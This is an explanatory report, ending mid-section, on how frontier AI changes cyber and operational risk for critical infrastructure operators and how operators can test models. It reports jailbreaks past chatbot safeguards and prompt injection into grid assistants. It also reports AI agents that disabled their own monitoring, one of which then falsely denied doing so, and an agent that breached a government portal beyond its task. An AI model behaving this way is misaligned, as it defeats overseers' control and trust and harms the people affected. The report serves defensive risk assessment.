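AISI tested the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. According to OpenAI, it worked on every malicious cyber request the company supplied, including longer tasks in which the model acted as an agent. Experts took six hours to develop it. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. OpenAI says this version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak that outside testers had found in a separate campaign.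 Because those jailbreaks were already known, this result doesn't show how long an expert would need to find a new one.

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although some models and kinds of request now take more expert time. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models. This means more work for an attacker who wants to make one attempt, but a criminal group can reuse a jailbreak until the developer notices. Six hours of work spread across 100 attacks is less than four minutes per attack.

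The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested products that the public can already use. In spring 2026, its investigators covertly questioned the four most used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They obtained a viable attack plan from each. Each plan took less than 12 hours, and two of the four targeted the electrical grid. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Every chatbot's safeguards responded at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them.

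The information in the plans was not new, but GAO concluded that the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. The study shows that a persistent user can succeed, but it can't establish how often a less persistent one would. Officials from the four companies generally told GAO that they would keep improving safety.

Although two of the plans were for the grid, the main lesson isn't specific to electricity. A water company or a railway has no reason to expect the same chatbots to protect it better. The plans also concerned physical attacks, so the finding is relevant to physical security staff as well as the cyber team. The sector does affect whether a particular plan would cause a blackout, because that depends on spare equipment and how the network reroutes power.

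An operator shouldn't count a developer's safeguards among its own barriers, because it can't inspect them or tell when they have failed. The safeguards may still delay an attacker, and monitoring may lead the developer to close the attacker's account.

### What the NCSC expects by 2028

Operators depend on intelligence agencies to learn whether anyone intends to attack, because model tests can't establish this. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources to project the threat up to 2028. AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency, according to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). The agency has also judged it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers will use AI tools to exploit known weaknesses in ageing infrastructure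 technology, The Record reports.

The NCSC's most specific forecast, made in November, was that attackers were "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure by 2028. "Highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80–90% on the fixed government scale the NCSC uses for such phrases.

That is the chance of at least one attack anywhere in the country's infrastructure. Suppose the UK had 1,000 operators, all equally at risk, and attacks occurred independently. An 85% chance of at least one attack would then correspond to an average of 1.9 attacks (because 1 − *e*^−1.9 ≈ 0.85), or about a 0.2% chance for each operator over the period. Real operators are not equally at risk, and an agency that expects one attack may well expect many. But a board that read the forecast as an 85% chance of an attack on its own company would overestimate its risk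 by a factor of hundreds. The forecast also doesn't cover how much damage the attack would do, or how much the AI would contribute to it.

The NCSC's Horne said that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against UK critical infrastructure and is the state best placed to do so (The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026). According to the same article, Beijing has repeatedly denied similar accusations.

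| Claim | Main basis |
|---|---|
| A model can take over a weakly defended business network | Model tests |
| Determined users can get past chatbots' safeguards | Tests of products before and after release |
| Suppliers are repairing many more flaws | Patches that suppliers have issued |
| China intends to use AI against UK infrastructure | Intelligence |
| Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK infrastructure by 2028 | NCSC judgement from intelligence and other sources |

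In the attack-path formula, intelligence mostly informs the rate of break-ins, and model tests inform the chance that an attacker gets further after breaking in. But the NCSC works with AISI and draws on open sources, so its forecasts may already reflect AISI's test results. An operator that raises its estimate of break-ins because of a test, and again because of a forecast based partly on that test, counts the same evidence twice.

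### Where the findings fit less well

Old systems are the most common complication. Suppliers have stopped repairing many of them, so as vulnerabilities are discovered faster, operators with old systems accumulate more that will never be fixed. Operators with modern systems have more maintenance to do. Replacing old systems is slow. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, lists skills gaps, high costs, cultural barriers and divided responsibility as obstacles in the public sector. Private operators may avoid some of these, but Horne blames cost-cutting for delayed upgrades across the economy.

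Small security teams, by contrast, make the range results fit better, since nobody defended AISI's networks.

Operators also rely on specialist suppliers, and model tests may not show how vulnerable those suppliers' software is. The ransomware attack on Synnovis, for example, affected hospitals through a pathology supplier, which a bank would not have. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 software whose source code the model could read, but the makers of a hospital's laboratory system or a railway's timetable software may keep their code private, and a model might find fewer flaws without it. Such products probably also attract less attention from well-meaning researchers, so a flaw may last longer before anyone reports it. An operator can't assume that its specialist software is safer or more dangerous than a web browser, so it has to ask what testing the supplier has done.

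### One flaw, two deadlines

Even when a finding about attackers applies fully in every sector, what an operator should do about it depends partly on how quickly it can patch. In May 2025 the NCSC warned that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use by attackers had already shrunk to days, and that AI would shorten it further. The warning applies equally to a bank and a hospital that use the same remote-access product.

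The bank can probably move its customers to a spare server, test the update and install it the same day. At the hospital, the product might connect to scanners whose manufacturer must approve any change. Updating at once could mean cancelled scans, and a faulty update could put the scanners out of use. A simple calculation shows how long each can reasonably wait:

days = *E* ÷ (*p* × *L* × *r* + *m*)

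*E* is the extra cost of an emergency update over a planned one, *p* is the daily chance that an attacker uses the flaw, and *L* is the resulting loss. The operator may be able to protect the system in the meantime, for example by disconnecting it from the internet. *r* is the share of the risk that remains with this protection in place, and *m* is the daily cost of operating that way. Without such protection, *r* is 1 and *m* is zero.

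Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack would cost either organisation £10 million. An emergency update costs the bank an extra £20,000 and the hospital an extra £500,000. The hospital can remove nine-tenths of the risk by isolating the scanners, which costs £10,000 a day in extra staff time. After a new test finding, both organisations raise *p* from 0.5% to 2%.

| | Wait at 0.5% a day | Wait at 2% a day |
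|---|---|---|
| Bank | 10 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Hospital, scanners still connected | 10 days | 2.5 days |
| Hospital, scanners isolated | 33 days | 17 days |

The bank should patch the same day whichever figure is right. The finding matters more for the hospital's plans, because a maintenance visit three weeks away is now too late.

The hospital's longer deadline for the update doesn't mean that it faces less danger. If harm to patients raised the loss to £100 million, even isolated scanners could wait only about 2.4 days for the update at the higher rate. The hospital also needs to isolate the scanners within hours, about as fast as the bank patches. At 2% a day and the original £10 million loss, each day with the scanners connected costs the hospital an expected £200,000, compared with £30,000 once it has isolated them. It can set a separate, later deadline for the update.

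## Attacks on industrial control systems: what needs sector-specific tests

The bank and the hospital could act on the same warning because they owned the same product. Findings about the controllers that run physical equipment are harder to apply from one operator to another, because both the controllers and the effects of tampering with them vary from plant to plant. An attacker who reaches a control network may also not know how to cause damage with it.

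### From access to damage

The security company Kaspersky reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, and only a handful reached any machinery. In one, an intruder destroyed the compressors of an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system by flooding them with liquid carbon dioxide, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, deleted itself because of a coding error, and its author had never finished the part meant to change the plant's settings. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) attributes the difference to engineering knowledge. Sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, but few attackers know which command will ruin a compressor.

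Some well-resourced groups are acquiring this knowledge without obvious help from AI. Dragos found that a group it calls KAMACITE spent 2025 mapping control loops across US infrastructure, according to Process Online's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026). In a control loop, a controller reads a sensor, compares the reading with a target and adjusts the equipment.

An attacker who understands the process may still have to defeat separate safety systems. A relief valve opens when pressure gets too high, and a protective relay trips a breaker when it senses an electrical fault, whatever the control screens show. The Triton malware, discovered in 2017, targeted the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant, but the plant shut down automatically before anything broke.

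Staff can also take over by hand, so an attacker who wants a long outage has to outlast them, which may not take long. In a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, as The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

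Stopping a service takes less knowledge than breaking equipment. The SANS Institute found that some defenders had focused on protecting their controllers when the weak point was the systems staff use to monitor and manage the process. If the screens go blank or staff stop trusting them, a company may decide to shut down its own plant. Since March 2026, a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has put false data on staff screens after gaining access to controllers in water, energy and government facilities.

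### A power grid, a water works and a railway

These obstacles differ between sectors, so the same finding, such as "the model took control of a controller", can mean very different things.

On a power grid, supply has to match demand from second to second, and a disturbance can spread before anyone reacts. Opening one breaker may have no effect, because power flows around the gap, or it may overload a neighbouring line and start a cascade of failures. An attacker has to know which will happen. In April 2026 the SANS Institute helped simulate this for Locked Shields, a NATO cyber defence exercise, by connecting model power stations to a model transmission system. When one team's generator failed, the shortage spread to its neighbours' networks, an effect that a test on a single substation would miss.

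Staff at a water works have more time to respond. Treated water in tanks can keep taps running for hours after the pumps stop, and staff can often run pumps by hand. The greater danger is an unnoticed change in water quality, which would have to escape detection by both sensors and laboratory tests. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that attackers caused pressure loss and flooding at utilities in at least seven US states over six months of 2026.

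Railway engineers design signalling to fail safe. If equipment loses power or contact, signals turn red and trains stop. A separate system, the interlocking, prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes. An attacker can therefore stop trains much more easily than make them collide. But a railway has no stored supply to draw on, as a water utility does, so passengers feel a stoppage within minutes. The manual fallback, in which staff authorise trains one at a time, can carry only a fraction of the usual traffic.

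### Booz Allen's factory

In October 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported that frontier models had met every objective across eight attack scenarios in its laboratory. Pogorelec describes the target as a stand-in for a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of IT and OT devices in the layered network zones of a working factory. The devices included real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm.

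*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests in which models started with only the boundaries of the subnetworks and no guidance on how operational technology (OT) works. In one run, a model reached the industrial control network just over 16 minutes after the perimeter was compromised. In the last scenario, a model found a robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. Booz Allen's rules required a person to approve any physical action first.

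The plant had firewalls, separated networks and security software on individual machines. These defenses slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often switched methods or found another route. Pogorelec doesn't mention any defenders who acted on the alarms. One controller initially rejected a command to stop, and a local setting on another device blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. Such a setting is worth copying because it doesn't depend on anybody noticing the intruder.

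The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal means of communication, as a skilled engineer could have done. They saved time by combining in one run work that used to take several specialists days. The result is most relevant to plants that still have default passwords, but one design flaw could exist in any plant. A single gateway held open, logged-in connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified, so access to the gateway gave access to all of them. An operator can check its own plant for this flaw without AI.

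Neither Pogorelec nor Townsend names the models or says how many attempts each success took. An operator therefore can't tell whether the public can use these models or how often they would succeed. The test also proved physical control without demonstrating harm, because a factory loses very little when a robotic arm moves.

### Sustaining a physical effect

A controller repeats its program many times a second and may overwrite an intruder's change on the next cycle. Even if the change survives, it may be too small or too brief to matter. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could overcome these obstacles. They connected four commercial controllers to computer simulations of four physical processes and tried five families of models on the resulting 16 combinations.

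Each agent began with a network connection to the controller, a description of the process and a harmful objective. It had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which controller settings mattered. The researchers scored each run from independent records of the network traffic, the controller and the simulated process, and ignored the agent's claims of success.

| Furthest point reached | Runs (of 240) |
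|---|---|
| No valid reading from the controller | 98 |
| A valid reading, but no change to a setting that affects the process | 5 |
| A change to such a setting, but no lasting harm | 62 |
| The harmful condition, sustained for the required time | 75 |

In 137 runs, the agent changed a setting that affected the process, but it sustained the harm in only 75 of them. Counting the change as a success would have given a success rate of 57% instead of 31%. Most failures came when the agent first tried to communicate with the controller or when it tried to make the damage last. Agents that could see more of the process sustained the harm after 64% of the changes that affected it, compared with 44% for agents that could see less. An intruder who has reached the control screens would probably see a good deal of the process.

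The 31% figure could be too high for a real plant because the agents had already reached the controller, the simulated processes were simplified, and no staff were there to intervene. It could also be too low because runs were short, averaging about half an hour of controller time, and because agents were barred from altering how the controller was managed and from running a continuous control program of their own. A real attacker would ignore such rules. Agents succeeded at least once on all 16 combinations of controller and process.

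Small differences between devices can still complicate an attack. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an attack from one WAGO controller model to another. The work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and ended by disabling the device. That outcome would be a failure for a spy who wanted quiet access, but it could cause an outage at a plant without a spare controller.

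### Frenos's attack plans

The security company Frenos tested planning, an earlier stage of an attack. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that Frenos gave ten models information about potential industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps needed to reach specific objectives. The models made 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, about 250 each.

| Models | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
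|---|---|
| Best three | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The gaps between scores are too wide to be due to chance, given the number of attempts. Oddly, an open-weight model scored higher than three models that Frenos placed at the frontier. Those three may have less knowledge of industrial systems, or they may have refused some of the requests. In either case, a model's general reputation was a poor guide to its score, which is a reason to test for this skill directly. Frenos didn't name any of the models, so an operator can't match the scores to products.

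Frenos scored plans that nobody carried out. A plan that looks right can still fail at the controller, as 98 of the *PLCBench* runs did before obtaining a single valid reading. The models also had information about the targets that a real intruder would have to gather. On the other hand, Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas said that the setup was fairly simple and that better tools could have improved the results. The 90% is best read as evidence that planning no longer holds back an attacker who has one of the three best models, not as the chance of a successful attack.

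Both companies sell security services. Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 OT assessments, and worried operators are likely to buy more. The companies also chose the targets, the objectives and what to publish. Their results may still be right, since *PLCBench*, by university researchers, also found that models can affect physical processes. But *PLCBench* reported a much lower success rate than the companies did, and enough of its method is public for others to check it.

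### The intrusion in Monterrey

Real attackers have done less than models have in laboratory tests. In January 2026 an unidentified intruder took over much of the office network of Monterrey's water and drainage utility, as part of a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files, and Dragos analysed more than 350 of them to study the intrusion at the utility.

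According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude did most of the technical work, and OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data. The attacker had shown no interest in plant systems and asked Claude only to explore the office network. Claude came across a server linking plant and office systems, identified its purpose and rated it a valuable target. It then researched the product and ran automated attempts to guess the password.

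All of the attempts failed. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the attacker gave up on the server and went to steal data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the plant's systems or got any view of how they were running. Help Net Security credits the utility's decent password practices, a defence that costs almost nothing and that Booz Allen's factory lacked.

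The attack probably failed partly because disrupting the water supply was not the attacker's priority. Someone with that goal might have kept trying or looked for another way in. Good passwords stopped this attempt, but the case does not show that they would stop a determined one. It also provides no evidence about whether the model could have harmed the water supply, because the attack never got that far.

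The important part for risk assessments is that the attacker found the plant at all. Far more criminals know how to attack office networks than control systems, and Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* warns that AI could steer those who attack office networks towards control systems. In the attack-path formula, this raises the chance of crossing to the control network even if the barrier is as strong as before, because a larger share of intruders try to cross it.

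Dragos also concluded that AI models had not given attackers any new OT-specific abilities, and that attacks run by AI alone were not yet occurring. This is a calm judgement for a company that sells OT security, but it is several months old, and attackers have since moved closer to the equipment. In August, US agencies including the NSA and CISA warned that hackers were using AI to target Siemens controllers in critical sectors (Kovacs, 2026, *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*). The hackers mostly exploit familiar weaknesses such as outdated software and devices exposed to the internet, as The IT Nerd notes of CISA's earlier warnings.

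### How a sector can build its own test

None of this evidence is enough for a water company or a railway to estimate how much service it would lose in an attack. To find out, a sector has to build a test around its own worst case. Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE), a method from the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory, suits this task. An operator first picks the few physical consequences it could least tolerate. It then maps the systems and people each consequence depends on, works out what an attacker would have to know and reach to cause it, and finally looks for changes that would make it impossible or much less severe. The laboratory designed CCE to protect plants, but the first three stages also produce the specification for an AI test.

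Suppose a water company decides that its worst outcomes are unsafe water and several days without supply. It then works out what would have to fail, and for how long, to cut off supply for several days. The pumps would have to stop, the tanks would have to run dry, and the staff would have to be unable to restart the pumps by hand. The test therefore needs a pumping system, realistic storage and a shift of staff, but not the billing system. Most general cyber ranges are instead designed starting from the network, and their tests end when the attacker controls it.

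The testbed can be cheap or expensive. *Implementation of an ICS Ransomware Testbed* (Spirito, King and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual control system that runs on a mid-range laptop and uses it for ransomware scenarios at a fictional nuclear plant. It rates each scenario for visibility, likelihood and consequence. A small utility could afford such a testbed, although virtual controllers don't always behave like real ones. *PLCBench* used real controllers with a simulated industrial process, which lets testers attempt serious damage safely. The Locked Shields power system was far bigger, with 69 physical control devices and 99 virtual machines, and its builders had to restore all of it overnight between sessions.

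AI developers have already taken part in sector-specific tests. In summer 2025, according to Anthropic, a US national laboratory used Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. When one of the researchers' tools failed, the model used another known technique instead. Much stronger models have since replaced Sonnet 4, so the exercise is now useful mainly as a design for future tests.

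Some runs should start in the office network and others inside the control network. If every run starts in the office network, the test may never reach the plant, as happened when an early model got stuck in the IT stages of AISI's Cooling Tower test. Starting inside the control network is also plausible, now that AISI has shown that models with their safeguards off can take over a hardened company network.

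### People, fallback and scoring

A test plant with no staff is too easy to attack. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, adding AI defenders cut attackers' success rates to between 0% and 55%. Those tests mostly used business networks. A control room has another kind of defender, the staff who run the process, and they may notice that a tank is emptying when the screen shows it full. A sector test should therefore use the people who would be on duty, including the night shift, and let them switch to manual operation when they see fit. Tim Conway of the SANS Institute describes the aim of the Locked Shields exercise as learning to "operate critical infrastructure through a successful attack".

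The score should be the service lost, since a success rate can rank attackers in the wrong order. Consider two invented models that attack the electricity supply of 100,000 customers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that cut the supply | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Time until staff restore it | 20 minutes | 3 days |
| Average loss per attempt | 27,000 customer-hours | 1,440,000 customer-hours |

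Model B does about 54 times as much harm as Model A, even though it succeeds only a quarter as often. If the two models stopped a water supply instead, and the tanks held 12 hours' worth of water, customers wouldn't notice Model A's attacks. Model B's attacks would still leave customers without water for an average of 1.2 million customer-hours, because the outages would continue for 60 hours after the tanks ran out.

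Testers should count threats to life separately, because a single unsafe train movement would barely change a total of passenger-hours. They should also have a human team run the same attack without an AI model, because otherwise they can't tell how much of the loss is due to the AI and how much to a badly protected plant.

| | Power grid | Water works | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst consequence | A blackout that spreads between regions and damages equipment that is slow to replace | Unsafe water reaches customers, or taps run dry for days | Trains stop across a region for days, or two trains receive conflicting routes |
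| Testbed | Real relays and controllers, connected to a grid simulation in which failures can spread | Real controllers, with simulated flow, water chemistry and storage | Real interlocking equipment, with simulated track, trains and timetable |
| People and fallback | Control-room staff, crews who switch equipment by hand, and a restart from blackout | Shift staff, laboratory sampling, and manual pumping and dosing | Signallers, drivers, and procedures for moving trains without signals |
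| Score | Customer-hours without power, and equipment damaged | Customer-hours without safe water | Passenger-hours lost, and any unsafe movement |

### Who should build one

Some parts of such a test can be shared across sectors. Factories and water works often use the same makes of controller, so an equipment maker could test how well a model attacks one of its products and share the result with all its customers. But the simulated process has to suit the sector, and whether staff can fall back on manual operation depends on the company and even on the shift.

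Few small utilities could pay for a testbed with real equipment, so a trade association, a regulator or a national laboratory would have to build one for them. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, which had no plant equipment, and developers may release several models in that time. But the plant equipment in a testbed might stay in service for a decade or more, so a sector could use the same testbed for successive generations of models.

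CCE also provides an argument against testing AI models at all. The method assumes that a capable attacker will get in, so the operator tries to make the worst outcome physically impossible. If the operator succeeds, that outcome can't happen however well a model scores. This argument is persuasive where an affordable engineering fix exists, such as the undersized dosing pump. But a grid operator can't prevent every cascading failure through engineering, and a railway can't stop its signals from turning red. For those risks, a sector test could indicate how quickly staff would have to respond and which weakness to fix first.

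Even so, a small water company should probably practise its manual fallback before it helps to pay for a testbed.

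## Testing the models that operators use themselves

A water company that uses an AI model in its work can be harmed by that model, even if no attacker ever uses AI against the company. The model might misread an alarm, invent a reading or do something nobody asked for. Developers' tests give some warning of these faults, but they can't show how a model would perform in a particular control room, so the operator has to do much of the testing itself.

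### What the model can affect

How much testing a model needs depends on what it can change. A water company could use the same model to draft letters to customers, to advise a controller which valve to close, or to close the valve itself. The company can withdraw a bad letter, and bad advice does harm only if the controller follows it. If the model operates the valve, only the plant's safety systems can limit the damage from a mistake.

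The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies sorts AI uses by their level in a plant's computer systems, from sensors and valves at level 0 to the business network at levels 4 and 5. Narrow predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3, for example to detect early signs of equipment failure. Large language models, the kind that frontier developers build, typically run in the business network and may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because they can invent plausible answers. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.

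Models have improved a great deal in the year since, and researchers are studying more direct control. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026), for example, applies a language-model agent to the real-time control of urban drainage. But even a much better model is hard to prove safe. If a model makes no serious error in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The table applies this rule to three hypothetical error-rate limits.

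| Use | Example | Highest tolerable rate of serious errors | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Drafting letters to customers | 1 in 50 | 150 |
| Advice to staff | Suggesting a response to an alarm | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Direct action | Opening and closing valves | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

A company could run 150 trials in a few days, or 3,000 if a program can mark the answers. Running 300,000 would require a simulation, and the results would be only as good as the simulation. If a model will act directly, the company therefore needs protection that doesn't depend on the model's record. Thapa and colleagues describe one approach, "bounded deployment", in which the operator limits what the system can do, what it connects to and how much damage it could cause. The company needs much less proof for a model that can adjust a pump only within limits enforced by a separate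 controller than for one with free control.

These uses can overlap. If controllers approve every suggestion without reading it, a model meant to advise is in effect acting directly. An office scheduling tool may determine which pumps engineers service, so its mistakes eventually affect the plant. The safest way to classify a use is by what would happen if nobody checked the model's output.

### Findings that carry over from pre-release tests

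Bad results in a developer's tests are usually a better guide to how a model will perform at an operator than good ones, because some faults remain wherever a company installs the model. If a model often invents figures in the developer's tests, a bank or a railway should expect the same. A model that did well may still fail when used with unfamiliar documents and software.

One such fault is obeying instructions hidden in documents. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as the same kind of text, and it can mistake one for the other. Outsiders can therefore influence an assistant that reads suppliers' notices, incident tickets and emails. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested Claude models on requests to a simulated power grid and found that they approved some unsafe requests when given a misleading note or incorrect records. A program that checks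 the model's decisions can fail in the same way if it relies on the same records, so the operator needs a check based on separate evidence.

Models also make false statements, though the software around them can stop some of these from reaching staff. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a control-room assistant for a digital twin, or working computer model, of the Greek electricity transmission network. A separate layer of software restricts which tools the language model can use, blocks consequential actions that nobody has approved, and fills in every number from the network data and calculations. Without this layer, the model made up values in all 30 runs where the data it needed was missing. Only 39% of its answers then had numbers that the data supported. This was a small open model, and a frontier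 model would probably invent less. But an operator could not learn from a test of the model alone how many of these errors the surrounding software could prevent.

Going beyond instructions is harder to guard against, as two cases at OpenAI showed in October 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent on a repair job disabled automatic alerts to the company's security team. The agent had an instruction not to send messages during a search and treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. On 6 October OpenAI discovered that another agent, while migrating a program, had removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version. That agent then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitoring.

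*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that both agents were doing ordinary engineering work and that OpenAI's systems stopped neither run automatically. OpenAI has since updated its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Operators need to guard against such behaviour before it is explained. For example, staff might tell a control-room assistant not to bother the night shift with routine messages, and it might silence an alarm as well. The operator can prevent this by keeping alarms, logs and safety limits on systems that the assistant has no permission to change. The operator should also check those systems directly, since the assistant's own account may be false.

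One of the two agents ran on GPT-6 Astra, which had done well in pre-release behaviour tests. OpenAI reported that it stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. The October case is consistent with these results, because the model still received some flags. Even if it had received none, the true rate could have been as high as about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, a company that gave the model 500 tasks a day could see about ten cases a year.

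An agent can also harm an operator that has never used it. On 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research public spending on medicine broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from another Australian institution, then retrieved public and non-public material from the portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that investigators had found no evidence of access to personal information. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case is weak evidence of how often a customer's product would do the same.

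An operator could cause such an incident or be the victim of one. A water company might ask an agent to compare its costs with those of neighbouring companies, and the agent might search for the figures in systems it isn't authorised to enter. Restricting which sites and accounts the agent can reach would prevent most of this. The company also needs somebody to read its security mailbox, in case someone reports that an agent has breached the company's own systems. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, and it used an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the next day, and it took nine days for the prime minister's office to hear of it.

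Developers also discover faults after testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model designed for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests. An operator should also expect to discover faults in its first months with a model, so it should start with work where faults would do little harm.

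Some developers also monitor their customers' agents, which helps but has gaps. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* states that the system can miss problems and doesn't cover requests sent through one of the company's interfaces. An operator that buys an assistant from a software vendor may have to ask which interface the product uses. The monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the system flags it, and OpenAI notes that stopping the request doesn't undo earlier actions. That delay may be tolerable when the agent is drafting a report, but not when it is issuing a switching command. There is also no general way to resume a conversation once the monitoring has stopped it, so staff must be able to carry on without the assistant if this happens during an incident.

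### What an operator must test for itself

Operators can use published studies as a starting point for judging accuracy. The Greek grid assistant succeeded in 93.7% of 590 runs across 118 control-room tasks, but its success rate was lower, at 86.7%, on tasks with several steps. It never took a consequential action without approval when the software layer was in place, but acted without approval in all 45 runs that required it when the layer was removed.

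However, the approver in these tests was a script that accepted the assistant's proposals. In three runs, the assistant proposed an action on one power line when the task called for two, and the script approved it as designed. The study can't show whether a human controller would have noticed the error or been too busy to catch it.

Tests on small networks can also make a model look more capable than it is. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) gave an agent 39 simulated grid emergencies to resolve on three standard test networks of increasing size.

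| Connection points in the network | Emergencies fully repaired | Emergencies at least improved |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 61.5% | 84.6% |
| 30 | 46.2% | 69.2% |
| 57 | 23.1% | 53.8% |

Chance could explain part of the decline because there were so few emergencies. But the agent also needed more steps on larger networks, an average of 42.5 compared with 13, and it often ran out of steps. A higher step limit might help. A real transmission grid can have thousands of connection points, so an electricity company should test on a model of its own network.

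A model's score on one subject is a poor guide to its performance on a related one. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026) tests models on enforcing environmental law, including the rules on sewage. GPT-5.5 with its extended reasoning turned off had the highest score on agricultural wastewater, 69.8, but came tenth on municipal sewage with 57.0. Neither score shows how well the model would help run a treatment works. A water company shouldn't choose its assistant from a general league table when a model's rank can change this much between two kinds of wastewater in the same benchmark.

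In finance, a model can be highly accurate and still be useless. In a hypothetical example, a bank handles a million payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent. Its model catches 95 of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones. The model classifies about 99.5% of all payments correctly, but it raises about 5,000 false alerts a day, and only one alert in 54 is real. That many false alerts could exhaust the team that investigates them, even though Pendleton and colleagues chose an unneeded fraud alert as their example of a mild failure. Whether this happens depends on how common fraud is among the bank's own customers, which no developer can test in advance.

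The most impressive results come from health. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The system's lead was smaller on the typical cases, so a hospital's benefit would depend on which patients it sees.

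Simulated cases leave out much of what makes an emergency department difficult, such as patients who go home before their results arrive and the queue of others waiting to be seen. The scores also compare the system with physicians working without it, but a hospital would probably have its physicians use the system. The hospital would then need to know whether they follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. It would also have to check that the system receives the right patient's records and that staff can cope when the system goes offline. The study is strong evidence that the system can diagnose, but patients' outcomes also depend on these other factors.

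Models are difficult to test on rare emergencies in any sector because an operator has few past examples. A water company may have had two serious contamination incidents in 20 years. Engineers can simulate more, but they will tend to simulate the kinds they already know about. A draft concept note from NIST suggests a partial remedy with its example of a plant-monitoring system that checks for conditions outside those in which its performance has been verified. If river water becomes cloudier than in any test case, such a system could warn staff to stop relying on the assistant.

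The time a model takes to answer matters more in some sectors than in others. An assistant that needs 20 seconds is fast enough for a storage tank that takes hours to empty, but too slow for a grid fault that spreads in seconds. The operator should measure response time on its own network during a flood of alarms, when the assistant and its users are busiest.

A model that works well on its own can give bad advice once it is linked to other software. If an update to the sensor system changes a flow reading from litres to cubic metres, the model may give advice that would suit a flow a thousand times smaller than the real one. The operator therefore has to test the whole chain with the software versions it will use. CISA and its partners also recommend sending data out of the plant network to the AI system, so that the AI system doesn't need standing access to the network. This protects the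 plant from intruders but doesn't prevent unit errors.

### When many operators depend on one model

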